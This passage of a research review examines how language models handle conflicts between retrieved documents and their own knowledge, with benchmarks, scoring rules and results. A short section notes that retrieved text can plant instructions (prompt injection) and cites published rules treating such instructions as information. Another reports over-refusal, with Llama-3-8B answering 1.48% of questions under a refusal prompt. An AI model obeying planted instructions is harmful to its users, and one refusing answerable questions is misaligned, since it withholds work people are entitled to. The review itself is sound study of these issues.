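Llama's reasoning could be quite poor. One question asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, and the false text named Philadelphia instead of Chicago. Llama correctly listed Daley's terms in Chicago, from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted Philadelphia because it had no information about him serving in any other city and the document was detailed.

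To improve this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of replies and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. Llama wrote both replies. If its closed-book answer was wrong, they gave it a correct text and asked it to explain why the text was right, which produced the preferred reply. To get the rejected reply, they told it falsely that the text was wrong and its memory right, and asked it to explain why. If its closed-book answer was right, they gave it an incorrect text, so the preferred reply was the explanation of why its memory was right, and the rejected reply was the explanation of why the text was right.

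Training raised the score of the fuller self-guided method from 53.5% to 62.4%. On TriviaQA, accuracy with false text rose from 34.0% to 61.0%, while accuracy with true text fell only from 86.7% to 85.3%.

The method trains on outcomes, because the researchers know which source is right when they choose the preferred reply. The model can learn which signs to look for when the evidence differs between cases where the text is right and cases where it is wrong. If the evidence is the same, the training pairs conflict, and the model may learn only how often text was false in training. The preferred explanations also come from a model that had already been told the conclusion, so a persuasive explanation doesn't prove that the model weighed the evidence.

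### Misleading text that people wrote

Researchers or their models wrote most of the false text in these experiments. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025; a different team from RARE's) instead uses posts from Reddit. Its benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 Reddit documents found by searching for those claims. The model has to judge each claim true or false. Many of the posts contain no outright falsehood but mislead through framing or omission. In one case, the claim and the post concern different years.

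All eight models did worse with a single retrieved document than with none, even though the prompt included a warning that the text might be unrelated or wrong. The losses ranged from 0.9 percentage points for o4-mini to 4.8 for Mistral 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest without documents, fell from 74.5% to 70.1%.

The decision rule helps explain this. About 60% of the related posts support the right verdict, and 40% are misleading. A model that is right 74.5% of the time should usually keep its own verdict when a related post contradicts it, because $r$ is well below $p$. The losses suggest that the models gave the posts more weight than they should have. Unrelated posts, which make up almost three quarters of the collection, may also have caused some of the losses.

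When the researchers supplied only misleading documents, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o did best, at 46.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.0%. These figures are weak evidence of how much misleading documents reduce accuracy. A document counts as misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, so the researchers selected the documents for their effect on a language model. GPT-4 would also have misjudged some of those claims without the document. A fairer baseline than guessing would be each model's accuracy without documents on the 788 claims that have a misleading document.

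Zeng, Gupta and colleagues also gave 64 cases to four people. The documents helped the two who knew little about politics and made little difference to the two experts. Four people are too few for much of a comparison with machines, but the result suggests that readers can recognise some of the misleading posts.

Health misinformation has also misled newer models. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, asked whether various treatments work and supplied one document at a time. Human assessors had rated some documents as helpful and others as harmful. Further documents came from a language model that had instructions to argue for the wrong answer. GPT-5 was right in the following shares of cases:

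| Document | General health questions | COVID-19 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, written by people | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Written by a model to argue the wrong side | 2.6% | 31.1% |

GPT-5 got some of the test questions wrong even without a document, but these were less than a fifth of the general health questions, so most of the errors in the last row must be answers that the document changed. With only 27 general health questions and 22 on COVID-19, the results are imprecise, especially in the first row.

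GPT-5 was about as accurate on the two subjects when given no document, but harmful documents reduced its accuracy far less on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models harder against misinformation about the pandemic. The model may also have been more confident in those answers. The documents also differed, since the COVID-19 ones came from news sites and the others from the general web.

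### Tests of newer models

A test of whether false text overrides a model's memory needs a control with harmless text. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) shows why, using GPT-4o, an older model. Without text, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions. It lost 56.8% of those correct answers when given three false passages, but it also lost 37.8% when given three Wikipedia passages that were meant to be correct. Only the difference, 19 percentage points, can fairly count as the effect of falsehood. The rest may come from poorly chosen passages, a different prompt or strict marking.

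*MisleadQA* (2026) separates false text from text that is true but doesn't apply to the question, such as a correct figure for A. O. Smith's 2023 sales when the question is about 2024. It tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without any text. False text led them to the intended wrong answer 75.4% of the time, and true text that didn't apply did so 29.3% of the time. One model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the second average considerably. Its rate was 72.8%, while the other five ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. Both averages fell when a question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly with the options in three different orders. Some of the answers that changed were therefore unreliable even without the text, and following the text may have been reasonable in those cases.

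In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 questions from PopQA. Each question followed one false sentence, such as a statement that David Nutter directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis. Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

In a second version, the prompt also included the model's own closed-book answer. The table shows how often each model still followed the false sentence, split by whether that answer was correct.

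| Model | Closed-book answer wrong | Closed-book answer right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83.0% | 56.6% |

Only Llama clearly resisted the text more when its remembered answer was right than when it was wrong. The other models behaved almost as if $r$ were 1, so their memory had little effect on their answers.

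The models could still produce the remembered answers. Jeripity Venkata showed models the same kind of false sentence, but warned that the document might contain errors and told them to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek followed it 70.8% of the time. A less direct change also made GPT-5.5 rely less on the text. When it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation and the user then said that a new source disagreed, it followed the source 84.0% of the time, and 71.0% of the time for the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, where its memory was presumably best.

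The models may not have made a mistake in the basic test. The false sentence came from the user with no source attached, and a person who writes "The director is David Nutter. Who is the director?" may want the model to take the first sentence as given. But a user hasn't vouched for a search result and often hasn't seen it, so the near-total deference in this experiment may not carry over to retrieved documents. Still, GPT-5's results on health questions show that a recent model can defer to retrieved documents far too much.

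A tester can remove much of this ambiguity by telling the model how reliable the documents are. Suppose the tester tells the model that half of the documents in a collection contain a wrong answer, and the model's memory is right 70% of the time on such questions. When the two disagree, the memory is right with probability 54%, the text with 23% and neither with 23%. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the model should answer from memory. If the tester instead tells it that 90% of the documents are right, the same model should follow the text. The tester can then run the same questions and passages under both statements, each with a collection for which it is true, and check whether the model changes its choice when it should.

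## When is it right to follow retrieved text that is false?

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has forged the A. O. Smith passage and asks a model to list the sales figures in it. A correct list includes $3,918.1 million, the forged total for 2024. If the model remembered the genuine total, $3,818.1 million, and listed that instead, it would hide the forgery from the auditor.

RARE's table would fail the correct list, because it never allows a model to repeat a false claim from the text. The context-only rule would pass it, because the list matches the text. If $s$ is the answer that the text states, whether true or false, the reply required under the context-only rule is

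$$r_{\text{ctx}} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the text states an answer,} \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines faithfulness in nearly this way. It pairs each question with two contexts that ideally differ only in the key information, and requires the model to answer from one and abstain on the other. *GRACE* (2026) applies the rule to each step of a model's reasoning, requiring every claim to have direct support in the text or follow logically from it. A model could therefore calculate A. O. Smith's 2024 sales by subtracting the decrease from the 2023 total, but it couldn't use a remembered figure in the calculation.

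If the question is what the company's sales were in 2024, the two rules require these replies:

| Case | Combined-knowledge rule | Context-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives the true figure | $3,818.1 million | $3,818.1 million |
| The text lacks the figure, and the model knows it | $3,818.1 million | Abstain |
| The text lacks the figure, and the model doesn't know it | Abstain | Abstain |
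| The text gives the forged figure, and the model knows the true one | $3,818.1 million | $3,918.1 million |
| The text gives the forged figure, and the model doesn't know the true one | Abstain | $3,918.1 million |

### The case for staying with the text

An answer from the retrieved text can cite a source that the reader can open and check, but an answer from the model's memory cannot. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires the model to refuse whenever the documents are insufficient, even if it could answer correctly from memory. Any answer it gives in that case counts as a hallucination, whether or not it is true.

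The rule also gives control to the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. If an airline changes its baggage allowance, it can replace one document and expect every answer to change. A model that mixed in the old allowance from training would mislead passengers, and the airline would have no document to correct.

A model should follow false retrieved text when the task is about what the text says. A summary of a misleading press release should include its misleading claims, and the answer to a question about a novel in which Napoleon won at Waterloo should follow the novel.

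The context-only formula is also more practical for testers. It doesn't include $K$, so they don't need a closed-book check, which brings problems with thresholds and wording. The required replies are the same for every model, which makes scores easier to compare.

A model that always follows the retrieved text discards its own knowledge and repeats any errors in the documents. In terms of the earlier decision rule, it treats the text as always the more reliable source. This is reasonable for an airline's own baggage policy, because the document determines the correct answer, but it is a poor assumption for pages from a web search. Song and colleagues concede that in many applications a model is expected to use its own knowledge, and they limit their rule to tasks in which every claim must come from the documents.

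### Benchmarks that reward the false answer

The usual way to make false text is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) describe in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They find questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, then replace every mention of the answer in the passage with a substitute, such as another entity of the same type or one chosen for its popularity. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls this the most popular way to test conflicts between the text and the model's memory.

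Models at the time could be very likely to repeat false retrieved text. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) altered every retrieved passage for a set of questions from Natural Questions. The model gave the substituted answer 68.12% of the time and never gave the original one.

Replacing a figure in a passage can make the passage contradict itself. If a program changes only A. O. Smith's 2024 sales total, to $3,918.1 million, sales in the passage fall by $34.7 million to a number higher than the 2023 total. A model that doesn't repeat the new total may be taking more of the passage into account than one that does.

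*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having a language model write the whole passage. Starting from multiple-choice grade-school science questions, this model invents several paragraphs of evidence for a wrong option, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. The prompt instructs the model under test to use only the information in the context, and the tester counts the wrong option as correct.

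GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. When given the false passages, it chose the option they supported only 47.5% of the time. People reached 95% on a sample, so the invented answer was easy to find. Ming and colleagues call the difference a gap in faithfulness, which is accurate because the prompt was explicit. But under the combined-knowledge rule, the true answer is the correct one for nearly all of these questions, so a model with a perfect score on this test would get almost none of them right.

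Whether an evaluation should include FaithEval's false passages depends on what the model is for. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes them and marks the false answer as correct. *Thomson* (2026) connects FaithEval to legal practice but uses only its other two parts, in which the documents lack the answer or contradict one another. That seems a better choice for a general legal assistant, because a lawyer needs to know when the case file is incomplete but rarely benefits from a model that accepts an obvious falsehood without comment. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that developers mostly work to make models accurate about the real world, which makes the false passages especially hard.

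A tester may also use false text only to check that a model answers from the text it is given rather than from memory. In *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), each document has a gap where the answer belongs, and the testers fill it with three different values in turn. For a question about when Mozart performed a piece, they would insert three different dates. A model that relied on memory would give the same date each time, so its answer could match the inserted date at most once.

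This is a good test of reading, but a high score doesn't show that the model should repeat those dates to a user. The tester could learn something similar without any falsehood by inventing a composer. The model would have no memory that contradicts the text, so both rules would require the same reply. The tester needs real names only to find out whether memory interferes with reading.

### Scoring refusals and citations

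Song and colleagues' work shows what the context-only rule looks like as a complete scoring system. The model receives five documents and has to cite one or more of them for each statement. Its Trust-Score is the average of three parts:

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(F1_{\text{GR}} + F1_{\text{AC}} + F1_{\text{GC}}\right).$$

The first part measures whether the model answers and refuses when it should, the second whether its answers are correct, and the third whether its citations support its statements. Each is an F1 score, a kind of average that is high only if both components are high.

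The correctness part ignores anything that the documents don't support. Let $A_G$ be the claims in the reference answer, $A_D$ the claims that the documents support, and $A_R$ the claims in the reply. The score for one question is

$$\frac{|A_G \cap A_D \cap A_R|}{|A_G \cap A_D|}.$$

Suppose a user asks for A. O. Smith's sales in 2023 and 2024, but the documents give only the 2023 total. A reply with just that total scores 1 for correctness. If the model adds the true 2024 total from memory, its correctness score stays at 1, but its citation score falls because no document supports the second statement. Ordinary scoring would give the longer reply twice as much credit for correctness as the shorter one.

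One supported claim is enough for the question to count as answerable, so the model should give the 2023 total and leave out the other rather than refuse. Song and colleagues used these principles to build Trust-Align, a training set of 19,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When the documents can't answer the question, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer.

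FaithEval's missing-answer test applies the same rule. Ming and colleagues had a language model edit passages to remove the evidence for the answer, and told the models under test to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. Every model scored 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. The scores don't separate true answers recalled from memory from other unwanted answers, so an operator can't use them to work out how often users would have received false information.

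### One conflict in several tasks

Most of these experiments rest on the assumption that the model should follow the text. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) instead varied the task while keeping the conflict between the text and the model's knowledge the same.

They first asked each model, using several wordings, whether each of two answers to a question was correct. They kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. In one example, the question is what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living, and the model's answer is fishing. One passage supports this answer. A second, from the original dataset, plausibly contradicts it by listing jobs in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. To get an implausible contradiction, they had GPT-4o rewrite a passage so that it violated common knowledge or logic.

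The models then received these passages in five tasks. They had to copy the sentence that answered the question, answer only from the text, answer only from memory, combine text and memory, or answer from two passages that disagreed. In the last two tasks, a full answer had to include both views. The table gives results for the first three, where only one answer was right. The copying scores measure word overlap, and the other scores are percentages of correct choices.

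| Model and task | Text agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, text only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2, memory only | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Qwen could copy a sentence that contradicted its memory as well as any other, so it could find the relevant claim. Its scores fell both when it had to answer a question from that claim and when it had to ignore the claim. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, had the same difficulty. On the text-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. On the memory-only task, a plausible passage cut its score by more than half, even with instructions to ignore everything it had been given.

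The memory-only scores are easy to misinterpret because the task counts the model's prior answer as right even when it is false. The plausible contradictions come from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, so a model that changed its answer after reading a contradiction may have become better informed. It still failed to follow the instruction, which matters to an operator who relies on instructions to enforce either rule.

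Adding an explanation to the plausible contradiction raised Qwen's text-only score from 70.2 to 85.5 and lowered its memory-only score from 25.7 to 4.1. A developer who tested such a change on only one task would see either a large improvement or a serious failure.

### How instructions change the score

The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. Song and colleagues found that models rarely refused when given the default prompt. When they added an instruction to refuse if the documents were insufficient, some models refused almost everything. Llama-3-8B answered only 1.48% of the ASQA questions, although the documents supported an answer to 64% of them.

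GPT-4 answered 86.81% of the questions under the same kind of prompt. Even if it answered every question that the documents supported, it must also have answered at least 63% of the unsupported ones. The same instruction made one model far too cautious, while GPT-4 still answered far too often. After Trust-Align training, Llama-3-8B answered 56.43% of the questions, much closer to the share that the documents supported.

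Instructions written for one problem can lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Ming and colleagues told models to reply "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information or multiple answers, then gave them normal passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

More forceful wording doesn't reliably help. Sun, Bai and Dredze compared mild instructions ("Try to answer based on…") with strict ones ("You MUST strictly and exclusively use…"). With the strict instructions, Mistral-7B's average score across their tasks rose from 45.66 to 49.48, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.21 to 30.83.

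Tan and colleagues add that models which follow instructions well are more likely to refuse when the prompt offers refusal as an option. A model may then score low because it followed the instruction rather than because it read the text poorly. This is also a risk in RARE, whose prompt and table are inconsistent. Testers should publish the exact instruction with the scores and run the test with at least two wordings of it. If the models' ranking changes with the wording, it is weak evidence of how they use text.

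### Reporting a claim without asserting it

Much of the dispute between the two rules disappears once the instruction makes clear whether the question is about the company or the passage. With the forged passage, the right answer to "What were A. O. Smith's sales in 2024?" is $3,818.1 million, and the right answer to "What total does this passage give for 2024?" is $3,918.1 million. A model can give both answers without contradicting itself.

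Models seem to repeat a false answer more often when the passage containing it is presented as someone's opinion. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions that each had answered correctly without text. They gave the models passages with substituted answers, presented either with a plain instruction or as someone's opinion. Presenting the passage as an opinion raised the share of replies containing the substituted answer from 47.73% to 76.34% for ChatGPT and from 77.41% to 89.71% for GPT-4, but only from 48.80% to 50.80% for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model.

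GPT-4 tended to report the opinion and then add what it knew. For a user this may be the best reply of all, because it shows what the text claims and why the claim may be wrong. But Zhang, Shi and colleagues designed a training reward that would penalise it. With $s$ for the substituted answer, $a$ for the original one, and positive constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, the main part of the reward is

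$$\begin{cases} +\alpha_0 & \text{if the reply contains } s \text{ but not } a, \\ -\alpha_1 & \text{if it contains neither,} \\ -\alpha_0 & \text{if it contains } a. \end{cases}$$

A reply that mentions both answers gets the same penalty as one that ignores the text, and an abstention also loses points.

Instructions such as "use only the documents" are harder to interpret, because they limit the model's sources without changing what the question is about. The user is still asking about A. O. Smith, and may never see the operator's instruction. Replying "$3,918.1 million" would make a false statement about the company, whereas replying "The supplied passage gives 2024 sales as $3,918.1 million" would be true and still follow the instruction.

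Naming the source also helps a model that doesn't know the real figure. The model can attribute the figure to the passage, whereas the combined-knowledge rule requires it to abstain. The user then gets the information without the model vouching for it, and can check the source.

However, attribution doesn't help much if the user treats the reported claim as advice. Sun, Bai and Dredze give an example in which someone asks whether they can treat a toothache at home. The altered passage recommends sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and putting motor oil on it, and the model repeats these suggestions. GPT-4o, used as the judge, marked the reply as incorrect because it was dangerous. Sun, Bai and Dredze count this as a judging error because GPT-4o was supposed to compare the reply with a reference answer of "Yes". That is fair for scoring, but no one should give this reply to a person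 with a toothache, and adding "according to the passage" would make it accurate but nearly as dangerous.

Attribution can also get lost when a program copies a number into a spreadsheet without the words around it, or when a user quotes the figure to a colleague without the source. So if the model has good reason to think that a claim is false and someone may act on it, it should give a warning as well as name the source. An operator can reasonably restrict where a model gets its answers, but this shouldn't stop the model from giving that warning.

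### Believing a text and obeying it

Retrieved text can contain instructions as well as claims, and a model can accept the claims without following the instructions. If the A. O. Smith passage told the reader to email the company's accounts department, the model could report that instruction to the user but should not send the email because of it. Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that training models to follow their context blindly could make them more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read.

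The large developers' published rules make the same distinction. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs had no authority by default, and the model was to treat them as information. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude models should likewise treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands.

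Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This is closer to weighing each source's reliability than to either fixed rule. The constitution also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from the context, and does not count this as lying. That would cover the auditor's list and the novel about Napoleon.

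A user can still give a document authority. If someone uploads a manual and asks the model to carry out its setup steps, the model follows them because the user asked it to. That request doesn't cover an unrelated command elsewhere in the manual, and it doesn't make the manual's factual claims true.

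## When should the model report a disagreement between sources?

Suppose a search returns both the genuine A. O. Smith passage and the forged one. The model could answer from memory, follow one of the passages or abstain. It could also tell the user that one document gives 2024 sales as $3,818.1 million and another gives $3,918.1 million. Because this last reply repeats a false claim, RARE's table doesn't allow it. Park and Lee's one-word reply, "conflict", reveals the disagreement but leaves out the figures.

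Reporting both figures helps most when neither is likely to be right on its own. If two independent sources are each right 60% of the time and they disagree, each has a 37.5% chance of being right, as in the earlier example of memory and text. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the model shouldn't give either figure as its answer. But a reply that lists both includes the true figure 75% of the time, and the user has only two documents to check. If one source is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, the weaker source is right in only 7% of their disagreements, so mentioning its figure adds little.

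### Noticing a conflict and saying so

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model facing a conflict should notice it, locate the conflicting information, and give a distinct answer for each side. They argue that users should choose between the answers themselves. Locating the conflict matters because two documents may disagree on only one point. The forged A. O. Smith passage has the wrong sales totals, but the model should still give a plain answer to a question about water heater volumes.

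Their experiments tested conflicts between the model's memory and a single passage. GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions of 9,083 entities from memory, and the researchers changed names, dates and other details to create contradictory passages. When asked whether a passage conflicted with its memory, GPT-3.5 detected only 14.4% of the conflicts, though it almost never reported one that wasn't there. When told to give separate answers from the passage and from memory, it got both right 3.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 56.9% with one written for the task. GPT-4 reached 65.6%. These models are old, and swapping words creates cruder conflicts than those in real documents.

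If a model notices a conflict but doesn't give the answers, the user has to read every document to find them. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about people and things that share a name. George Washington's occupation, for example, depends on whether the question is about the US president, an inventor or a jazz trombonist. When GPT-3.5 gave none of the correct answers, it had nearly always declined to answer, often by saying that several people had that name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B often made a worse mistake, giving one person's occupation as if there were no others.

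Telling a model to report conflicts doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model (0.8 billion parameters) pairs of documents that disagreed and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of its replies. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

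Assefa and Cho could tell from the model's internal activity which document it was using, and a separate pattern tracked whether it would mention that the documents conflicted. Adjusting the activity linked to disclosure made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had given a one-sided answer. At least in this small model, choosing a source and disclosing the conflict seem to be separate steps, so improving one may not improve the other.

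In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a method for handling conflicts that they call transparent, but only developers can see how it works, not users. The method scores how closely the retrieved text matches the question's topic, how well the facts in the text and the question agree, and how likely the model is to know the answer already, then uses these scores to steer the reply. The retrieved text replaced the model's remembered answer about 4% of the time when the score for the model's own knowledge was above 0.7, compared with about 42% when it was below 0.3.

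The method detected conflicts better than ordinary prompting did, with an F1 score of 84.3 against 71.2. It is unclear whether it makes the model less likely to be misled by false text. The abstract reports a 29.3-point fall in how often misleading text overrides the model's knowledge, but the results show an increase, from 19.5 to 61.9 on one dataset. Users still get a single answer with no mention of the conflict, although a developer could use the same scores to decide when to add a notice.

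### Five kinds of disagreement

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right reply depends on why the sources disagree. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, sorts search results into five types and requires a different behaviour for each:

| Type | Example | Required behaviour | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page says the Titanic set sail on 10 April 1912, another says April 1912 | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 161 |
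| Complementary information | The biggest airport differs by land area and by passenger numbers | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Pages disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise the views neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Pages of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
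| Misinformation | A page gives the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* | Ignore the false source | 5 |

Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them. For example, a page that rounds A. O. Smith's 2024 sales to $3.8 billion doesn't conflict with the company's filing. A page that gives the 2023 total is outdated if someone asks for the company's latest annual sales, and the forged passage is misinformation.

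Cattan and colleagues took 458 queries from existing datasets that they expected to produce conflicts, and paired each query with an average of 9.2 Google Search results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each case independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result.

The annotators worked from longer extracts of each page because short search snippets could create false conflicts. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A system that cuts documents into short passages could create the same problem.

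The paper counts 65% of the cases as conflicts, but this includes cases where the sources give complementary information and every answer can be correct. The sources contradicted each other in 182 cases, or 40%.

### How often are the sources false?

Only five of the 458 cases were misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most false pages out of the top results. They also warn that, because they selected the queries, the proportions don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary searches. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25% of unambiguous questions retrieved contradictory evidence, which gives a rough idea of how common contradictions are.

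The five cases are also not a count of false pages. If every result for a query repeats the same error, the annotators would see no conflict. They may also classify a false claim on a contested topic under conflicting opinions. Other collections can be much less reliable than the top ten Google results. In the Reddit posts about political claims, for example, about 40% of the related posts were misleading.

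Still, outdated information was twelve times as common as misinformation in CONFLICTS, which suggests that tests built on fabricated falsehoods don't represent ordinary search well. They can measure how badly a model handles a false document, but not how often it will encounter one. To create realistic conflicts about A. O. Smith, a tester should probably use last year's filing more often than a forged one.

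Natural errors may also look different from planted ones. In the *Prison Break* case, the wrong release date, 30 May 2017, is the date the season ended. A model that reads both pages can work out how the error arose, which it couldn't do if a program had inserted a random date.

Rare events are hard to study without creating more examples of them. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples, 1,004 of them misinformation, built partly by having GPT-5 write the conflicting evidence. The dataset is large enough to compare models, but it can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts occur.

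In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took 96 CONFLICTS queries whose sources agreed and planted a wrong answer in one source for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered cases as misinformation, and 3.1% of the originals. If those rates held across CONFLICTS, the model would flag about three of the five real cases and about 14 of the other 453. Only about one flag in six would be right:

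$$\frac{5 \times 0.521}{5 \times 0.521 + 453 \times 0.031} \approx 0.16.$$

These false alarms would do harm, because the required behaviour for misinformation is to ignore the source.

### Does knowing the type help?

Cattan and colleagues asked five models to name the type of conflict. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time. A model that always chose "no conflict" would score 35%. They then had models write replies, and a language model judged whether each reply followed the required behaviour. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on:

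| Type | No type given | Model predicts the type first | Correct type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Predicting the type of conflict helped most with conflicting opinions, where replies otherwise tended to give only one side or favour it heavily. It made replies slightly worse when the sources didn't conflict. The replies that failed there often hedged or listed several possible answers when the sources gave only one.

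Measuring only accuracy would miss most of these failures, since the same model included the correct answer in 90.8% of the cases that had one when it wasn't given the type. Part of the low score on opinions may come from the prompt, which specified a "concise answer" and didn't mention disagreements. Giving a single view could be a reasonable response to that prompt.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write replies using the same basic prompt, and their judge passed 87.9% of them, compared with the 65.7% Cattan and colleagues had reported for that model. The hosted model may have changed in the meantime, but Khatri and colleagues say their judge was more lenient. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

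In the newer study, giving the model the correct type raised compliance from 87.9% to 95.3%. Types predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 91.6%, but predicted types had no significant benefit under a second judge. The correct type helped under both judges. Knowing the type therefore seems useful, but models may not yet predict it well enough to help users much.

Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a cheaper classifier could predict the type. They tested 11 that return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Each correctly identified between 50.0% and 67.0% of the types, compared with 70.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ten of the 11, the final replies followed the required behaviour about as often as when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the type. A developer may therefore not need a full language model for this step.

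### The first document's advantage

ContextConflict uses six types of conflict instead of five. Three call for a single answer: misinformation, temporal conflicts (facts have changed), and inferential conflicts (one source contains faulty reasoning). The other three call for a balanced summary: conflicts of perspective, ambiguity (as when two people share a name), and granularity (as when one diagnosis is a syndrome and another is the germ that causes it).

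Yang and colleagues tested seven models. The best scores on the types with a single answer were 68.0% for temporal conflicts, 61.5% for misinformation and 44.3% for inferential conflicts. For the summaries, they measured how much each text contributed to the reply. They gave a separate language model different subsets of the texts and checked how probable it found the reply each time. The contribution of text $i$ is the average improvement from adding it, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ texts could be added one at a time:

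$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\right].$$

Here $B_\pi$ is the set of texts added before text $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens given only the texts in the set $S$. A text contributes a lot if adding it makes the reply much more probable.

All seven models favoured the first text. For Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution in the ambiguity cases, compared with an equal share of about a third, since each case had about three texts. Whichever text came first still had an advantage when the order was random. A reply can therefore mention every view and still draw mostly on the document the retriever ranked first.

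The model should report the same disagreement whatever order the documents are in, because the order doesn't change what the sources claim. A tester can check this by shuffling the documents. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its label for the type of conflict in 9.4% of cases, compared with 3.4% when they ran the same input twice.

### False balance

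Conflicting sources don't always deserve equal attention. If a model presented the forged A. O. Smith passage and the company's own results as two views, it would make the forgery seem more credible and fail to answer a simple question. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the term "false balance" for presenting an established scientific finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. It reports that models didn't shift towards false balance when users sounded sceptical about climate change. But responding to a sceptical user is a different test from handling a retrieved document that argues against the consensus.

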